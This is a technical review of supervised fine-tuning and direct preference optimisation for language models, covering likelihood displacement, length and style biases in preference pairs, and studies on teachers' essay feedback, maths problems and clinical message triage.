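A larger $\beta$ makes the loss level off sooner. With $\beta = 0.5$, the same change in log-probabilities would have reduced the loss to 0.007 and practically ended training on this pair. With $\beta = 0.01$, the loss would still have been 0.644. High values therefore keep the model close to its starting point. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summaries. OpenAI's developer guide *Fine-Tuning Techniques* (2025) suggests starting at around 1, though its worked example uses 0.1.

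In the original experiments, on models of up to 6 billion weights, GPT-4 preferred the DPO model's Reddit summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the standard reinforcement learning method. More SFT on the preferred summaries alone did not significantly improve results. Since DPO used the same preferred summaries, its gain must have come from the contrast with the rejected ones. This is early support for the argument that pairs contain something demonstrations lack.

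### When the preferred answer becomes less likely

In the invented pair, the preferred answer falls to 37% of its original probability, while the rejected answer becomes about 60,000 times less likely. The loss depends only on the difference between the two changes in log-probability, so it would still be 0.313 if the final log-probabilities had been −30 and −38, or −90 and −98.

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this effect likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. The average log-probability of the preferred answers falls even as the loss falls. Because probabilities add up to one, other answers must become more probable. The displacement is benign if those answers are about as good as the preferred one, for instance a paraphrase, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

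To see where the probability goes, they trained models on a single prompt that asked whether the model agreed with a statement. Each answer was a single token. The table gives the largest drop in probability during training, averaged over ten runs.

| Model | Trained to prefer | Probability of preferred answer | Notable gains by answers with another meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 to 0.01 | "Yes" |
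| Gemma-2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 to 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 to 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 to 0.03 | None |

Training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" can make it say "Yes". A model represents each token as a list of numbers, and DPO moves the model's internal state in the direction of the preferred token's list minus the rejected token's. Suppose each list had only one number, for agreement: +1 for "Yes", −1 for "No" and −2 for "Never". Then "No" minus "Never" is +1, so DPO moves the state towards agreement. This makes "No" more likely relative to "Never", as intended, but also makes "Yes" more likely relative to both.

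Real tokens have thousands of such numbers, but Razin and colleagues proved that the same arithmetic applies, and that displacement tends to be worse when the two answers are similar. For longer answers, they derived a similarity score from the model's internal states. When they trained models on sets of 512 pairs, the score exactly predicted the order of the results: the higher a set's score, the more the probability of the preferred answers fell. Sets with low scores raised that probability. The number of characters that differed between the two answers was not a useful predictor.

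They then trained two models to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of answers the models had written themselves. The refusal rate fell instead, from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. In more than 70% of the pairs both answers were refusals, so the models were learning to prefer one refusal to another. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest similarity raised refusal rates. Adding an SFT term to the loss also prevented the drop, but raised refusal rates less.

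This complicates teaching expert judgement, because a specialist who compares two competent treatment plans produces the kind of pair that causes displacement. Discarding the closest pairs did no harm when both responses were refusals, but in medicine it could remove the fine distinctions the developer hired the specialist to make. Razin and colleagues did not test expert comparisons of this kind, and they note that DPO often improves general instruction-following, which suggests that displacement is often benign.

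Researchers are still proposing remedies. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex $f$-Divergences* (2026) replaces the KL penalty with other measures of distance, and *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) links the problem to pairs with a weak or ambiguous preference. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) points out that two models can reach the same loss by moving probability between answers in very different ways.

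### Where each loss leads

Yin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences*, compared what the two losses require of a perfectly trained model. With one demonstration per prompt, an SFT loss of zero means that the demonstrated answer has a probability of 1. A DPO loss of zero means that the rejected answer's probability has gone to 0, but the preferred answer's need not go to 1. Their Theorem 1 states this, and a case with three possible answers proves it:

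| | Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Answer in no pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| SFT with zero loss | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| A DPO model with zero loss | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.8 |

After DPO training, the model mostly gives answers that were not in its training pairs. DPO has taken the model beyond its examples if these answers are better than the preferred ones. But they can also be worse, in which case training has damaged the model even though the loss looked perfect.

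The example also shows that when a pair always has the same winner, $\beta$ slows the model's departure from the reference but never halts it, because the loss keeps falling as the gap widens. Developers therefore usually stop training after one or two passes through the data. In a study of infertility treatment discussed later, extra passes led to a collapse.

When experts disagree, DPO has a stopping point, but a different one from SFT's. Suppose the 100 teachers can choose only between the correction and the question. After SFT, the model corrects 60% of the time. If DPO then starts from that model and trains on many such votes, the closed-form solution multiplies the model's 1.5 to 1 odds of correcting by $(0.6/0.4)^{1/\beta}$. With $\beta = 1$, the model corrects 69% of the time. With $\beta = 0.1$, it corrects 99% of the time, so a modest majority becomes a near-certain rule. This is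 useful if the majority is right and the minority careless. But if the 40 who chose the question are the better teachers, DPO nearly eliminates their answer, which the model still gave 40% of the time after SFT.

### Six preferences about code

Yin and colleagues predicted from their theorem that SFT alone is enough when the best answer is known, and that DPO after SFT helps when there may be a better answer than any in the data. They put preferences for correctness, security and freedom from "code smells" (signs of poor structure) in the first category. They put preferences for speed, low complexity and brevity in the second, because usually nobody can prove that a program is the fastest or shortest possible.

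The researchers built training pairs from up to 4,500 programming problems, with solutions by people and by three code models. Software tools rather than people chose the better program in each pair, for example by counting processor instructions or tokens. The researchers then trained six models with 1 to 7 billion weights and had each generate five programs for each of 500 test problems. The table shows how many of the six models did better with each method. A problem counts as solved if at least one of the five programs passes all tests and meets the preference.

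| Preference | Problems solved: SFT alone – SFT then DPO | Share of correct programs that meet the preference: SFT alone – SFT then DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 5 – 0 (one tie) | |
| Few code smells | 6 – 0 | 5 – 1 |
| Speed | 2 – 4 | 1 – 5 |
| Low complexity | 5 – 1 | 2 – 3 (one tie) |
| Brevity | 2 – 4 | 0 – 6 |

On a separate security benchmark, each method scored higher than the other for three models. DPO without SFT was usually much weaker than either.

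These results support the first half of the prediction. The second half holds fairly well for brevity but only partly for speed. The four models that solved more problems with fast programs after DPO gained only one or two problems out of 500, while one of the models that did worse solved 13 fewer. On complexity, five of the six models did better with SFT alone. Yin and colleagues attribute this to DPO producing fewer working programs, though those that worked were sometimes simpler. They had also observed that the probability of the preferred programs fell during DPO, even when SFT came first, which fits that explanation.

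The models learned much of the preference from SFT. Before training, 30.0% of the correct programs by Qwen2.5-Coder 7B were simpler than the reference solution. SFT on simple programs raised this to 96.2%, and DPO then raised it to 97.6%. Demonstrations can teach a preference very well if someone selects them by a consistent criterion that is visible in the text. This weakens the usual argument, at least for preferences as uniform as "write less complex code". The coding experiments include nothing quite like a teacher's choice between correcting and asking, which depends on the case.

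Mixing the SFT and DPO losses may work better than applying them in sequence. The team's version starts mostly as SFT and shifts towards DPO as the model becomes more confident. For speed, complexity and brevity, it solved more problems than sequential training in 14 of 18 comparisons, but it was no better than plain SFT at correctness.

### What a pair adds, and why SFT comes first

The advantage of a pair is clearest in the invented doctor's letter, which has 39 tokens of phrasing and one drug name. Suppose a specialist compares two letters that are identical except for the drug, which comes last. The 39 shared tokens have the same probabilities in both letters, so they cancel in the DPO loss, and the whole training signal comes from the choice of drug. SFT would have trained the model mostly on the phrasing. But such close pairs are prone to displacement.

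A pair also identifies what the expert rejected, which SFT cannot do. If it contains the teacher's rejected correction, training pushes directly against "Change", its first word. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Index SLM Technical Report* that in open-ended writing a single demonstration is rarely the only good answer, and that preferences help most where people can tell better answers from worse ones but could not list all the acceptable ones. After SFT, they trained their 1.9-billion-weight chat model on more than 100,000 pairs. Its scores for writing and open questions rose on their own test of about 300 prompts, while its knowledge and reasoning scores hardly changed.

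That last result is what the closed-form solution would suggest. DPO multiplies the reference model's probabilities, so an answer with almost no probability needs an enormous reward to become common. *P$^2$-DPO* (2026), which applies DPO to models that interpret images, concludes that the method cannot teach answers the reference model would never give. A language model gives every text some tiny probability, but the conclusion holds in practice. If a model has never learned that two drugs interact, a specialist's preference for the safer plan may teach it to avoid one phrase in one kind of case, but it won't teach it how the drugs interact. OpenAI likewise advises against DPO for completely new tasks.

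The main reason to run SFT first is that it makes expert-like answers likely enough for preference training to select among them. SFT also supplies a suitable reference model, because in the original recipe the SFT model writes the answers that people compare. When Rafailov and colleagues had only a public dataset of answer pairs written by an unknown model, they first ran SFT on the preferred answers to bring their own model closer to the data. According to OpenAI, a model that already tends towards the right answers needs smaller changes during DPO, which makes training more stable.

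*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) identifies another gap, which is that the loss contains no signal to raise the probability of a good answer that appears in no pair. Such an answer may still gain probability, as in the three-answer example, but not because anyone preferred it. The paper's theory and experiments also suggest that better preferred answers help a lot, while the quality of the rejected answers often matters little. The Olmo 3 result seems to conflict with this, because its preferred answers were poor enough to make the model worse under SFT but still helped under DPO. Both findings may hold if the preferred answers have to be clearly better than the rejected ones, and the quality of the preferred answers then determines how far the model can improve.

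A pair also does not isolate the expert's reason for preferring one response, so a model can lower the loss by learning an irrelevant difference, such as courtesy. In the work on essay feedback, style alone was enough to identify the preferred response in some pairs. Developers can reduce the problem by collecting pairs that differ in only one respect, or by varying the irrelevant differences so that the safer plan is sometimes the ruder one.

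### Longer answers

Researchers have studied length more than any other irrelevant difference. The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the same small change to each token's log-probability adds up to more in a longer answer. Suppose the preferred answer has 200 tokens and the rejected one 100, and training raises the log-probability of every token in both by 0.05. The preferred answer gains 10 and the rejected one 5. With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.474, although the model has learned nothing about which answer is better.

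*Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024) traces part of the problem to this sum and corrects it by using the same number of tokens from each answer. The data also contribute. According to *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), the reward models that label many datasets favour long answers, so most preferred answers are much longer than the rejected ones, and models write longer answers after DPO. Park and Ermon (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, added a length penalty and improved win rates by up to 20% in comparisons that controlled for length. The judge in these comparisons was GPT-4, which is known to favour wordy answers.

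A developer can check whether expert pairs favour length by counting how often the longer answer won. If it won 80% of the time, a model could agree with the experts in 80% of cases just by preferring the longer answer. The experts may have had a good reason for their choices, such as a necessary warning in the longer answers, but the developer could not tell from the agreement rate alone whether the model had learned about warnings or only learned to write more.

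### Fixed pairs and the model's own answers

*DCRM* (2025) sorts common preference datasets into those where both answers in a pair come from one model, those where the answers come from different models or people, and those that always prefer the stronger model's answer. Pairs are on-policy when the model being trained wrote both answers. A fixed dataset can be on-policy only at the start, because as training changes the model, it stops making some of the mistakes in the pairs and begins to make new ones that the pairs don't contain.

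Online DPO avoids this by making new pairs throughout training. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes it, each step has four parts:

1. The current model writes several answers to each prompt.
2. A reward model scores them.
3. The highest-scoring answer becomes the preferred one and the lowest-scoring the rejected one.
4. The model takes one DPO training step on these pairs, and the process starts again.

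This brings back the reward model that DPO had removed. In expert work, no specialist could judge thousands of new answers at every step, so the reward model would have to score them instead, and its errors would enter the training data.

Fresh pairs, made from the model's own answers, are not always better either. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice ...?*, trained three models on the same prompts, using either a fixed set of answers or each model's own. A model judge chose the preferred answer in both conditions. The table gives length-adjusted win rates against a set of reference answers.

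| | Before DPO | Fixed pairs | Own answers | Fixed pairs twice | Fixed pairs, then own answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 24.6% | 27.7% | 34.0% | 27.8% | 40.6% |
| Zephyr-7B | 8.1% | 20.8% | 13.7% | 23.8% | 33.3% |
| Phi-2 (2.7B) | 5.8% | 6.0% | 4.2% | 6.4% | 4.9% |

Llama-3, the strongest model at the start, gained three times as much from its own answers as from the fixed pairs. Zephyr at first gained less than half as much from its own answers as from the fixed pairs, but benefited greatly from its own answers after a round on fixed pairs. Phi-2 got worse on its own answers. Sun and colleagues suggest that a model first needs varied examples to acquire a preference, and later needs high-quality ones to refine it. Phi-2 may have got worse simply because choosing the better of two bad answers teaches little about good ones. The same results show that DPO's effect on length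 depends on the data, since the fixed pairs more than doubled the average length of Zephyr's answers but shortened Llama-3's.

As a short cut, many projects use the expert's written answer as the preferred one and the model's answer as the rejected one. Pan and colleagues show that this can bring DPO very close to SFT. If $\beta$ is 1 and the rejected answers come from the reference model, the best DPO model reproduces the distribution of the preferred answers, which is also the target of SFT. Renewing the rejected answers during training does not help, at least in a simplified version of that set-up, where DPO again reduces to SFT on the preferred answers. Such pairs also record no choice by the expert, who may never have seen the rejected answer.

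Expert-written answers can also do harm when their style is far from the model's own. For safety training, Li and colleagues first used refusals written by people as the preferred answers. Their SFT model assigned these texts very low probability, and training it towards them made it refuse too often and lose earlier abilities. Both problems disappeared when they instructed the model to write the preferred refusals itself. This suggests that a project with specialists should ask them to choose between plans the model has written, and use their own writing for the SFT stage.

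## Teachers' essay feedback and mathematics problems

Tan and colleagues used experts' own writing both as the demonstrations for SFT and as the preferred answers in DPO pairs. Sixty-one English teachers, with an average of 8.25 years of experience, wrote the 3,021 comments on 448 pupils' essays for 18 writing assignments. For mathematics, the team took 1,477 practice problems from Illustrative Mathematics, a published American curriculum. The problems came from 20 units, ranging from sixth grade (ages 11 to 12) to second-year algebra.

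The team trained on nine of the assignments and ten of the units and tested on the rest. The models were Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each SFT example paired an essay or unit description with something a person had written for it. Each DPO pair marked the person's text as preferred over a model's text for the same essay or unit, but no teacher compared the two. The paper lists SFT and DPO as separate variants and does not describe running DPO on the SFT model, so it tests each method alone rather than the two-stage pipeline.

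### Comments in the teachers' manner

SFT made the models' comments look more like the teachers', and then overshot:

| Share of comments that contain | Teachers | Models after SFT |
|---|---|---|
| Any question | 27% | 41.5% |
| A closed question, which implies its own answer | 12.5% | 23% |
| Criticism | 19% | 29% |
| Praise | 22% | 27% |

For every kind of comment, the SFT models used a smaller vocabulary than the teachers, and they repeated three-word phrases three to four times as often. Their comments did become more varied in meaning, however. Tan and colleagues converted each comment into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measured how similar the comments on the same assignment were. For the Qwen model, the average similarity fell from 0.312 to 0.249, close to the teachers' 0.246.

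Recurring phrases included "Great start!", "This looks like your claim" and "Is this necessary?" On one essay about driverless cars, the Qwen model produced praise for the evidence and a question about how it connected to the claim, then repeated the question for another sentence. That question would suit almost any essay that contains a quotation. A teacher reading the same essay noticed that one paragraph gave much the same reason as the one before it, and suggested combining them. On another driverless-car essay, a teacher wrote a comment that required reading both the quotation and the pupil's point: "The above quotation does not speak about energy efficiency."

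A stock question is no use when the pupil's next sentence already answers it. The appendix includes the comments but not the essays, so readers cannot check how often this happened, but the model judges' ratings give some idea. The judges counted a comment as accurate if its description of the writing was true and any correction it proposed was valid.

| Comments judged accurate | Before training | After SFT | After DPO |
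|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 88.4% | 75.0% | 81.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 82.3% | 75.1% | 81.1% |

The teachers scored 88.6%, about the same as the Llama model before it was trained on their feedback. After training, the model scored 13 points lower than the teachers. Ratings of relevance fell by similar amounts. Some of the fall may reflect the judges' preferences, because the researchers found legitimate feedback among the teachers' comments that the judges had rejected. Examples included friendly praise for a pupil who keeps in touch with the library and the terse "comma after to". A model that learns to write such comments will lose marks for them too. But the teachers also lost those marks and still scored far higher than the trained model.

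The results fit the earlier argument that the SFT loss depends mostly on phrasing, though Tan and colleagues did not test that argument. The training set was also small. Nine assignments would supply about 1,500 comments, which isn't many for learning when a question is worth asking.

### New wording for the same exercises

Tan and colleagues sorted the mathematics problems into nine types by what the pupil has to do. In "compute" problems, the pupil finds an answer, such as the solution of an equation. In "construct" problems, the pupil produces a graph, table, expression or similar representation. The other types include judging whether a claim is true and finding the mistake in someone's working. Compute problems made up 49% of the curriculum's problems and 81% of those written by six untrained models. Compute and construct problems together made up 96% of the untrained models' problems,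 and the share was still 96% after SFT or DPO.

In a statistics unit of the curriculum, pupils have to invent five numbers with a mean of 10 and a median of 12. The appendix contains five problems that the Qwen model wrote for the same unit after SFT. Two are about books that pupils read over the summer, two are about visitors to a park and one is about pets. In each, pupils are given data and have to produce a chart or an average.

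Judged by self-BLEU, a score for how many short word sequences a set of texts has in common, DPO made the Llama model's problems much more varied. The score fell from 0.771 to 0.489, not far from the curriculum's 0.394. But the share of problems that could be solved also fell, from 92.6% to 76.1%, and the share that could be understood fell from 96.2% to 81.8%. The team measured variety only among problems that passed these checks, so gibberish did not lower the score, but the model was still writing the same few exercises in different words. The Qwen model's problems mostly remained solvable after DPO (95.8%), but they were still much more alike than the curriculum's, with a score of 0.760.

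The mathematics training may have been too light to change much. Ten units would supply about 740 problems, or 23 batches of 32. If each problem appeared once per pass, SFT made about 46 updates to the weights and DPO about 23. The learning rate for SFT, which sets the size of each update, was a twentieth of the rate used for essay feedback. According to the paper, training ran until convergence, but I would not take the unchanged 96% as proof that SFT cannot teach a model to write other kinds of problem.

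### Range of moves and fit to the pupil

The study's main measures concern the range of things that teachers ask pupils to do. A model could match this range and still give every pupil the wrong comment. It could also choose well from a narrower range, since some of the variety among the 61 teachers must come from personal habit. The teachers' mix is not ideal either, as 48% of their comments asked only for a mechanical fix, and Tan and colleagues describe the human material as constrained.

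The accuracy ratings come closest to measuring fit, and they are the best evidence here that SFT copied teachers' expressions without the judgement behind them. They are a lenient test, though, since stock questions pass it.

*Evaluating Feedback Focus and Pedagogical Adaptivity in LLM-Generated Feedback on Student Writing* (2026) comes closer to testing judgement, by checking whether the mix of feedback changes from one draft to the next, as an expert teacher's does. LearnLM, a Google model fine-tuned for education, had the overall mix closest to the teachers', while some larger general models were among the furthest away. This suggests that suitable training can broaden a model's range. But a mix that changes between drafts doesn't show whether a particular comment suited its pupil. To find out, researchers would have to give several teachers and the model the same passage and candidate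 comments, then compare the model's choice with the teachers'.

A language model, Claude Sonnet 5, labelled the types of problem and comment. The researchers refined its instructions on 200 examples per task, then labelled 100 new ones by hand. They agreed with the model on 88% of the mathematics problems, 96% of the labels for what a comment asked the pupil to do, and 92% of the labels for how it was phrased. Errors of that size cannot explain a gap between 49% and 81%, but they make it hard to draw conclusions about changes within the seven rarer types, which made up 4% of the problems.

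The size of the fine-tuned models is a bigger concern. Ren and colleagues found that stronger models learned a method from the same solutions whose length weaker models copied. A larger model might therefore learn more from the same teachers' comments, but Tan and colleagues did not fine-tune any of the larger models. Without fine-tuning, those models also gave less varied comments than the teachers did, so size alone does not produce that variety.

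### Pairs that style gives away

When Tan and colleagues ran DPO on essay feedback, the loss collapsed almost immediately, which they attribute to differences in style between teachers' and models' comments. Teachers write notes like "Awk wording" and leave typing errors in, while models write polished sentences. An earlier attempt, with a higher learning rate and two passes through the data, had produced malformed comments. The final run changed the mix of comments little, and the Llama model's comments shared even more wording with one another than before training (a Self-BLEU of 0.673, up from 0.504).

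A model can bring the DPO loss on such a pair close to zero without learning why a teacher would ask rather than correct. Suppose the rejected comment has 40 tokens, $\beta$ is 0.1, and training makes each of those tokens three times less likely but leaves the probability of the teacher's comment unchanged. The difference between the two changes in log-probability is then $40 \times \log 3$, or about 44, and the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.012. At that loss, the pair has almost no further effect on the model.

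Even without the collapse, the pairs would have trained the model on the wrong distinction, because nobody had checked that the rejected comments were worse. The preferred and rejected comments reliably differed only in who had written them. The paper does not name the model that wrote the rejected comments, but the six untrained models in the study wrote accurate comments between 82% and 100% of the time, compared with 89% for the teachers.

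Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, found a similar collapse in safety training. When they used GPT-4o's answers as the preferred ones and the model's own as the rejected ones, the loss fell to nearly zero within a few steps, and a simple classifier could separate the two sets with almost no overlap. They also compared several ways of building pairs from the same 10,000 prompts. The table gives the share of 100 harmful test requests that still got a fully harmful answer after DPO.

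| Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's choice in an existing dataset | Model's own | 64% | 68% |
| People's choice in an existing dataset | Dataset's rejected answer | 27% | 41% |
| Model's own, picked by a reward model | Model's own | 16% | 29% |

The Llama model gave harmful answers more than twice as often when its own answers replaced the dataset's rejected ones, although the preferred answers stayed the same. Style may not be the only cause. These models had already been through SFT for safety, so some of their "rejected" answers were probably safer than the "preferred" ones.

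Removing one difference at a time did not help. For one model, the rate went from 51% to 49% after matching the lengths, 60% after stripping formatting marks, and 53% after matching how closely the answers addressed the prompt. Scores on general benchmarks hardly depended on how the team built the pairs, so a developer who checked only those scores would have missed the problem.

### Building pairs that style cannot solve

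A developer can look for this shortcut before training. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, derive how well a single feature of style predicts the preferred answer when one source always wins. If the feature appears in a share $p_w$ of the preferred answers and $p_l$ of the rejected ones, the best rule based on it is right with probability

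$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,|p_w - p_l|.$$

If 40% of teachers' comments and 90% of a model's end with a full stop, punctuation alone is enough to tell them apart 75% of the time. Collecting more comments from the same sources does not lower that figure. A model can also combine many such features.

Curci and colleagues tested this on pairs in which the larger model's answer was always labelled as preferred to the smaller one's, the method used to build Olmo 3's pairs. They gave a classifier 11 formatting features, such as bold type, and no information about content or length. On school mathematics problems, it scored a random preferred answer above a random rejected one 83% of the time for one pair of models and 100% for another (its AUROC). DPO on such pairs barely changed a small OLMo 2 model's average benchmark score (down 0.14 points), while DPO on pairs from many models, ranked by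 a model judge, raised it by 4.80 points. Using answers from nine models without a judge produced part of the gain for three of the four models tested.

The teachers' comments already came from 61 writers, but that variety doesn't help if a teacher's comment is always preferred. The simplest remedy is to have one model write both comments. For the driverless-car essay, it could write a correction and a question of similar length and tone, and a teacher would choose between them. Over many essays, teachers would choose the question only some of the time, so predicting their choice would require reading the essay.

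Zhu (2026), in *Structured Style-Rewrite with Chain-of-Thought Planning for Low-Resource Character Dialogue*, shows how to control pairs this closely. The task was to rewrite plain Chinese sentences in the voice of a fictional character, using a model with 1.7 billion weights that first writes a short plan and then the sentence. After SFT, Zhu built the pairs in three steps:

1. The SFT model wrote the rejected sentence from a prompt that left out the character's typical words and punctuation, so it kept the meaning but sounded bland.
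2. Zhu discarded pairs whose lengths differed too much, keeping ratios between 0.6 and 1.5.
3. Zhu copied the preferred answer's plan into the rejected answer. Identical opening text cancels in the DPO loss, so only the final sentences could affect training.

Without the third step, the model ranked every training pair correctly by step 60, but its style score, which counts only sentences that keep the original meaning, was 0.610, the same as after SFT alone. With shared plans, it ranked between 82% and 95% of pairs correctly, and the score rose to 0.632, a small gain on 150 test sentences. The preferred answers also became less likely throughout training, an effect called displacement that closely matched pairs tend to cause.

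Zhu wanted to teach style, so these pairs match in content and differ in style. For teachers' feedback, a developer would instead have to keep the length, tone and quoted passage the same and vary what the teacher asks the pupil to do.

Developers who already have mismatched pairs may still be able to use them. In *Style-Debiased DPO*, Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026) trained a model to answer questions about a set of articles from memory, using the reference answer as the preferred response and the model's own answer as the rejected one. According to a model judge, two thirds of the rejected answers were factually correct and differed only in style. Ordinary DPO improved accuracy by at most 0.6 points over a baseline of 56.2%, whether or not those pairs were included.

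Their method keeps the style-only pairs but swaps the preferred and rejected answers and gives these pairs half weight. There are two swapped pairs for every pair with a real factual difference, so if the style difference is about the same in every pair, the pushes towards the reference answers' style cancel, at least at the start of training. Accuracy rose to an average of 58.6% over three runs, with 59.2% in the best. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) examines a related remedy, which adds "ties", pairs of answers of equal merit that differ only on the surface.

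Yamamoto and Kawahara's judge could check the rejected answers against the source articles. Essay feedback has no comparable source that shows whether a pupil needed a question or a correction, so someone would have to use a teacher's judgement to decide which pairs of comments are equally good.

*Triplets Better Than Pairs* (2026) describes self-play fine-tuning, which replaces the rejected answers with new ones as the model improves. This should narrow the gap in style between the rejected and preferred answers, but the result is still close to plain imitation.

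Small edits are another source of closely matched pairs. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) has a stronger model revise the trained model's answer and uses the revision as the preferred one, so the two texts are much more alike than if the stronger model had written its own answer. Some teachers already make such revisions. *Understanding Teacher Revisions of Large Language Model-Generated Feedback* (2026) examines 1,349 AI-written comments checked by 117 teachers. The teachers edited about 20% of the comments, which gives roughly 270 pairs, and half of the teachers edited none. The edits tended to shorten long comments and replace explanations with brief corrections. DPO on these pairs might therefore teach a model mainly to be brief and corrective, whether the teachers had good reasons for those edits or were short of time.

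Developers can also create the rejected answer by making a good one worse. *Towards Pedagogically Aligned LLM Tutors for Math Mistake Remediation* (2026) used 29,390 pairs made by degrading one teaching quality at a time. Among the pairs its researchers read, many answers meant to be less clear were paraphrases that were just as good for teaching.

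## Clinical classification, triage and diagnosis

Tan and colleagues tested SFT and DPO separately on teachers' work. Savage, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested the two-stage pipeline directly in *Fine-Tuning Methods for Large Language Models in Clinical Medicine*, comparing SFT alone with SFT followed by DPO. They used two freely available models, Llama3 8B from Meta and Mistral 7B v2 from Mistral AI, and datasets small enough for a single hospital to collect.

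For each task, the researchers trained the model with SFT, chose the version that did best on a small development set, and trained that version further with DPO on the same training cases. They then compared the original, SFT and DPO models on cases kept out of training.

### Four tasks and the source of each answer

| Task | Training cases | Test cases | Preferred answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
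| Classification: possible urinary infection or not | 300 | 200 | Physician's diagnosis | The other diagnosis |
| Diagnosis and treatment questions | 4,095 | 410 | Answer in the exam key | A random wrong option |
| Summaries of hospital notes | 4,500 | 300 | GPT-4's summary | Llama 2's summary |
| Triage of patients' messages | 1,300 | 200 | One physician's decision | The other decision |

The classification task has a strict rule. A patient with white blood cells in the urine and urinary symptoms has a possible infection, and a patient with the cells alone does not. GPT-4 wrote the cases, and three physicians corrected and varied them. (The paper's table gives a total of 700 cases and its text gives 800. The subsets add up to 800.)

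The diagnosis questions came from MedQA, a collection of medical licensing exam questions. The team removed the answer options, so the models had to write their own answers, and at least two physicians graded each one. The first two graders agreed 97.2% of the time. The models also summarised synthetic discharge notes in two or three sentences, and GPT-4 rated the summaries from 1 to 5.

The triage messages came from real patients at Stanford's outpatient clinics. The model had to classify each message by whether it was urgent and whether a physician or a medical assistant should answer it. One physician on the team labelled 2,400 messages, and the team dropped 600 that were ambiguous or needed no response.

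### Results after each stage

Savage and colleagues scored classification and triage with F1, a number between 0 and 1. For a given class, F1 combines the share of cases in that class that the model finds with the share of its positive answers that are right.

| | Llama3 before training | Llama3 after SFT | Llama3 after DPO | Mistral before training | Mistral after SFT | Mistral after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
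| Classification (F1) | 0.63 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Diagnosis and treatment (accuracy) | 7% | 28% | 36% | 22% | 33% | 40% |
| Summaries (rating out of 5) | 4.11 | 4.21 | 4.34 | 3.93 | 3.98 | 4.08 |
| Triage: who should answer (F1) | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.49 | 0.52 or 0.58 | 0.66 |
| Triage: urgency (F1) | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.85 |

SFT nearly solved the classification task, and DPO did not improve on it. Llama3's drop from 0.98 to 0.95 could easily be chance (p = 0.55). With DPO, each model answered about 30 more of the 410 exam questions correctly. DPO slightly improved the summaries and substantially improved the choice of who should answer. It improved judgements of urgency for Llama3 but not for Mistral.

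After SFT, Mistral's score for choosing who should answer is 0.52 in the paper's abstract but 0.58 in its text. 0.52 is probably right, because it fits the error rates that the team published separately, and 0.58 is also Llama3's score.

DPO training was slower than SFT. On one graphics processor, a thousand training steps on the classification task took about 20 minutes with SFT and 50 with DPO, while the summary task took 50 and 160 minutes. DPO's compute requirement is given as two to three times that of SFT in the abstract and two to four times in the text, but either costs little compared with a physician's time.

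SFT was enough where a written rule decided the answer, and DPO helped where none did, which appears to support the usual argument. However, the triage results are much less clear once the errors are separated by type.

### Urgent messages that the models missed

An earlier version of the study, *Fine Tuning Large Language Models for Medicine* (Savage, Ma and colleagues, 2024), includes the rates behind the triage scores:

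| Share handled correctly | Llama3 before training | Llama3 after SFT | Llama3 after DPO | Mistral before training | Mistral after SFT | Mistral after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent messages | 89% | 76% | 63% | 63% | 64% | 76% |
| Non-urgent messages | 70% | 69% | 90% | 85% | 83% | 78% |
| Messages for a physician | 30% | 34% | 80% | 20% | 25% | 64% |
| Messages for a medical assistant | 99% | 99% | 84% | 94% | 95% | 89% |

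After DPO, Llama3 missed 37% of the urgent messages, up from 24% after SFT and 11% before any training. Yet its F1 for urgency rose to 0.91, probably because the team calculated F1 for the non-urgent class. All six urgency scores match these rates if the team did so and about 17% of the test messages were urgent. In that case, a program that marked every message as non-urgent would also score about 0.9.

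Mistral changed in the opposite direction. After DPO it caught 76% of the urgent messages, up from 64%, but it also raised a few more false alarms, and its F1 fell. By the published F1 scores, DPO helped only Llama3 with urgency. For patients with urgent symptoms such as chest pain, however, Mistral is the model that improved, because it missed fewer urgent messages.

Both changes partly reflect how readily each model answers "urgent". Averaging the two rates removes much of that effect, and on this average DPO raised Llama3 from 72.5% to 76.5% and Mistral from 73.5% to 77%. DPO may therefore have improved both models a little, but Llama3 remained below the 79.5% it scored before any fine-tuning.

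### A weak starting point for DPO

The gain in choosing who should answer is larger and also holds under the same check. The average of the two rates rose from 66.5% to 82% for Llama3 and from 60% to 76.5% for Mistral. However, SFT had helped surprisingly little on this task, so it was easy to beat.

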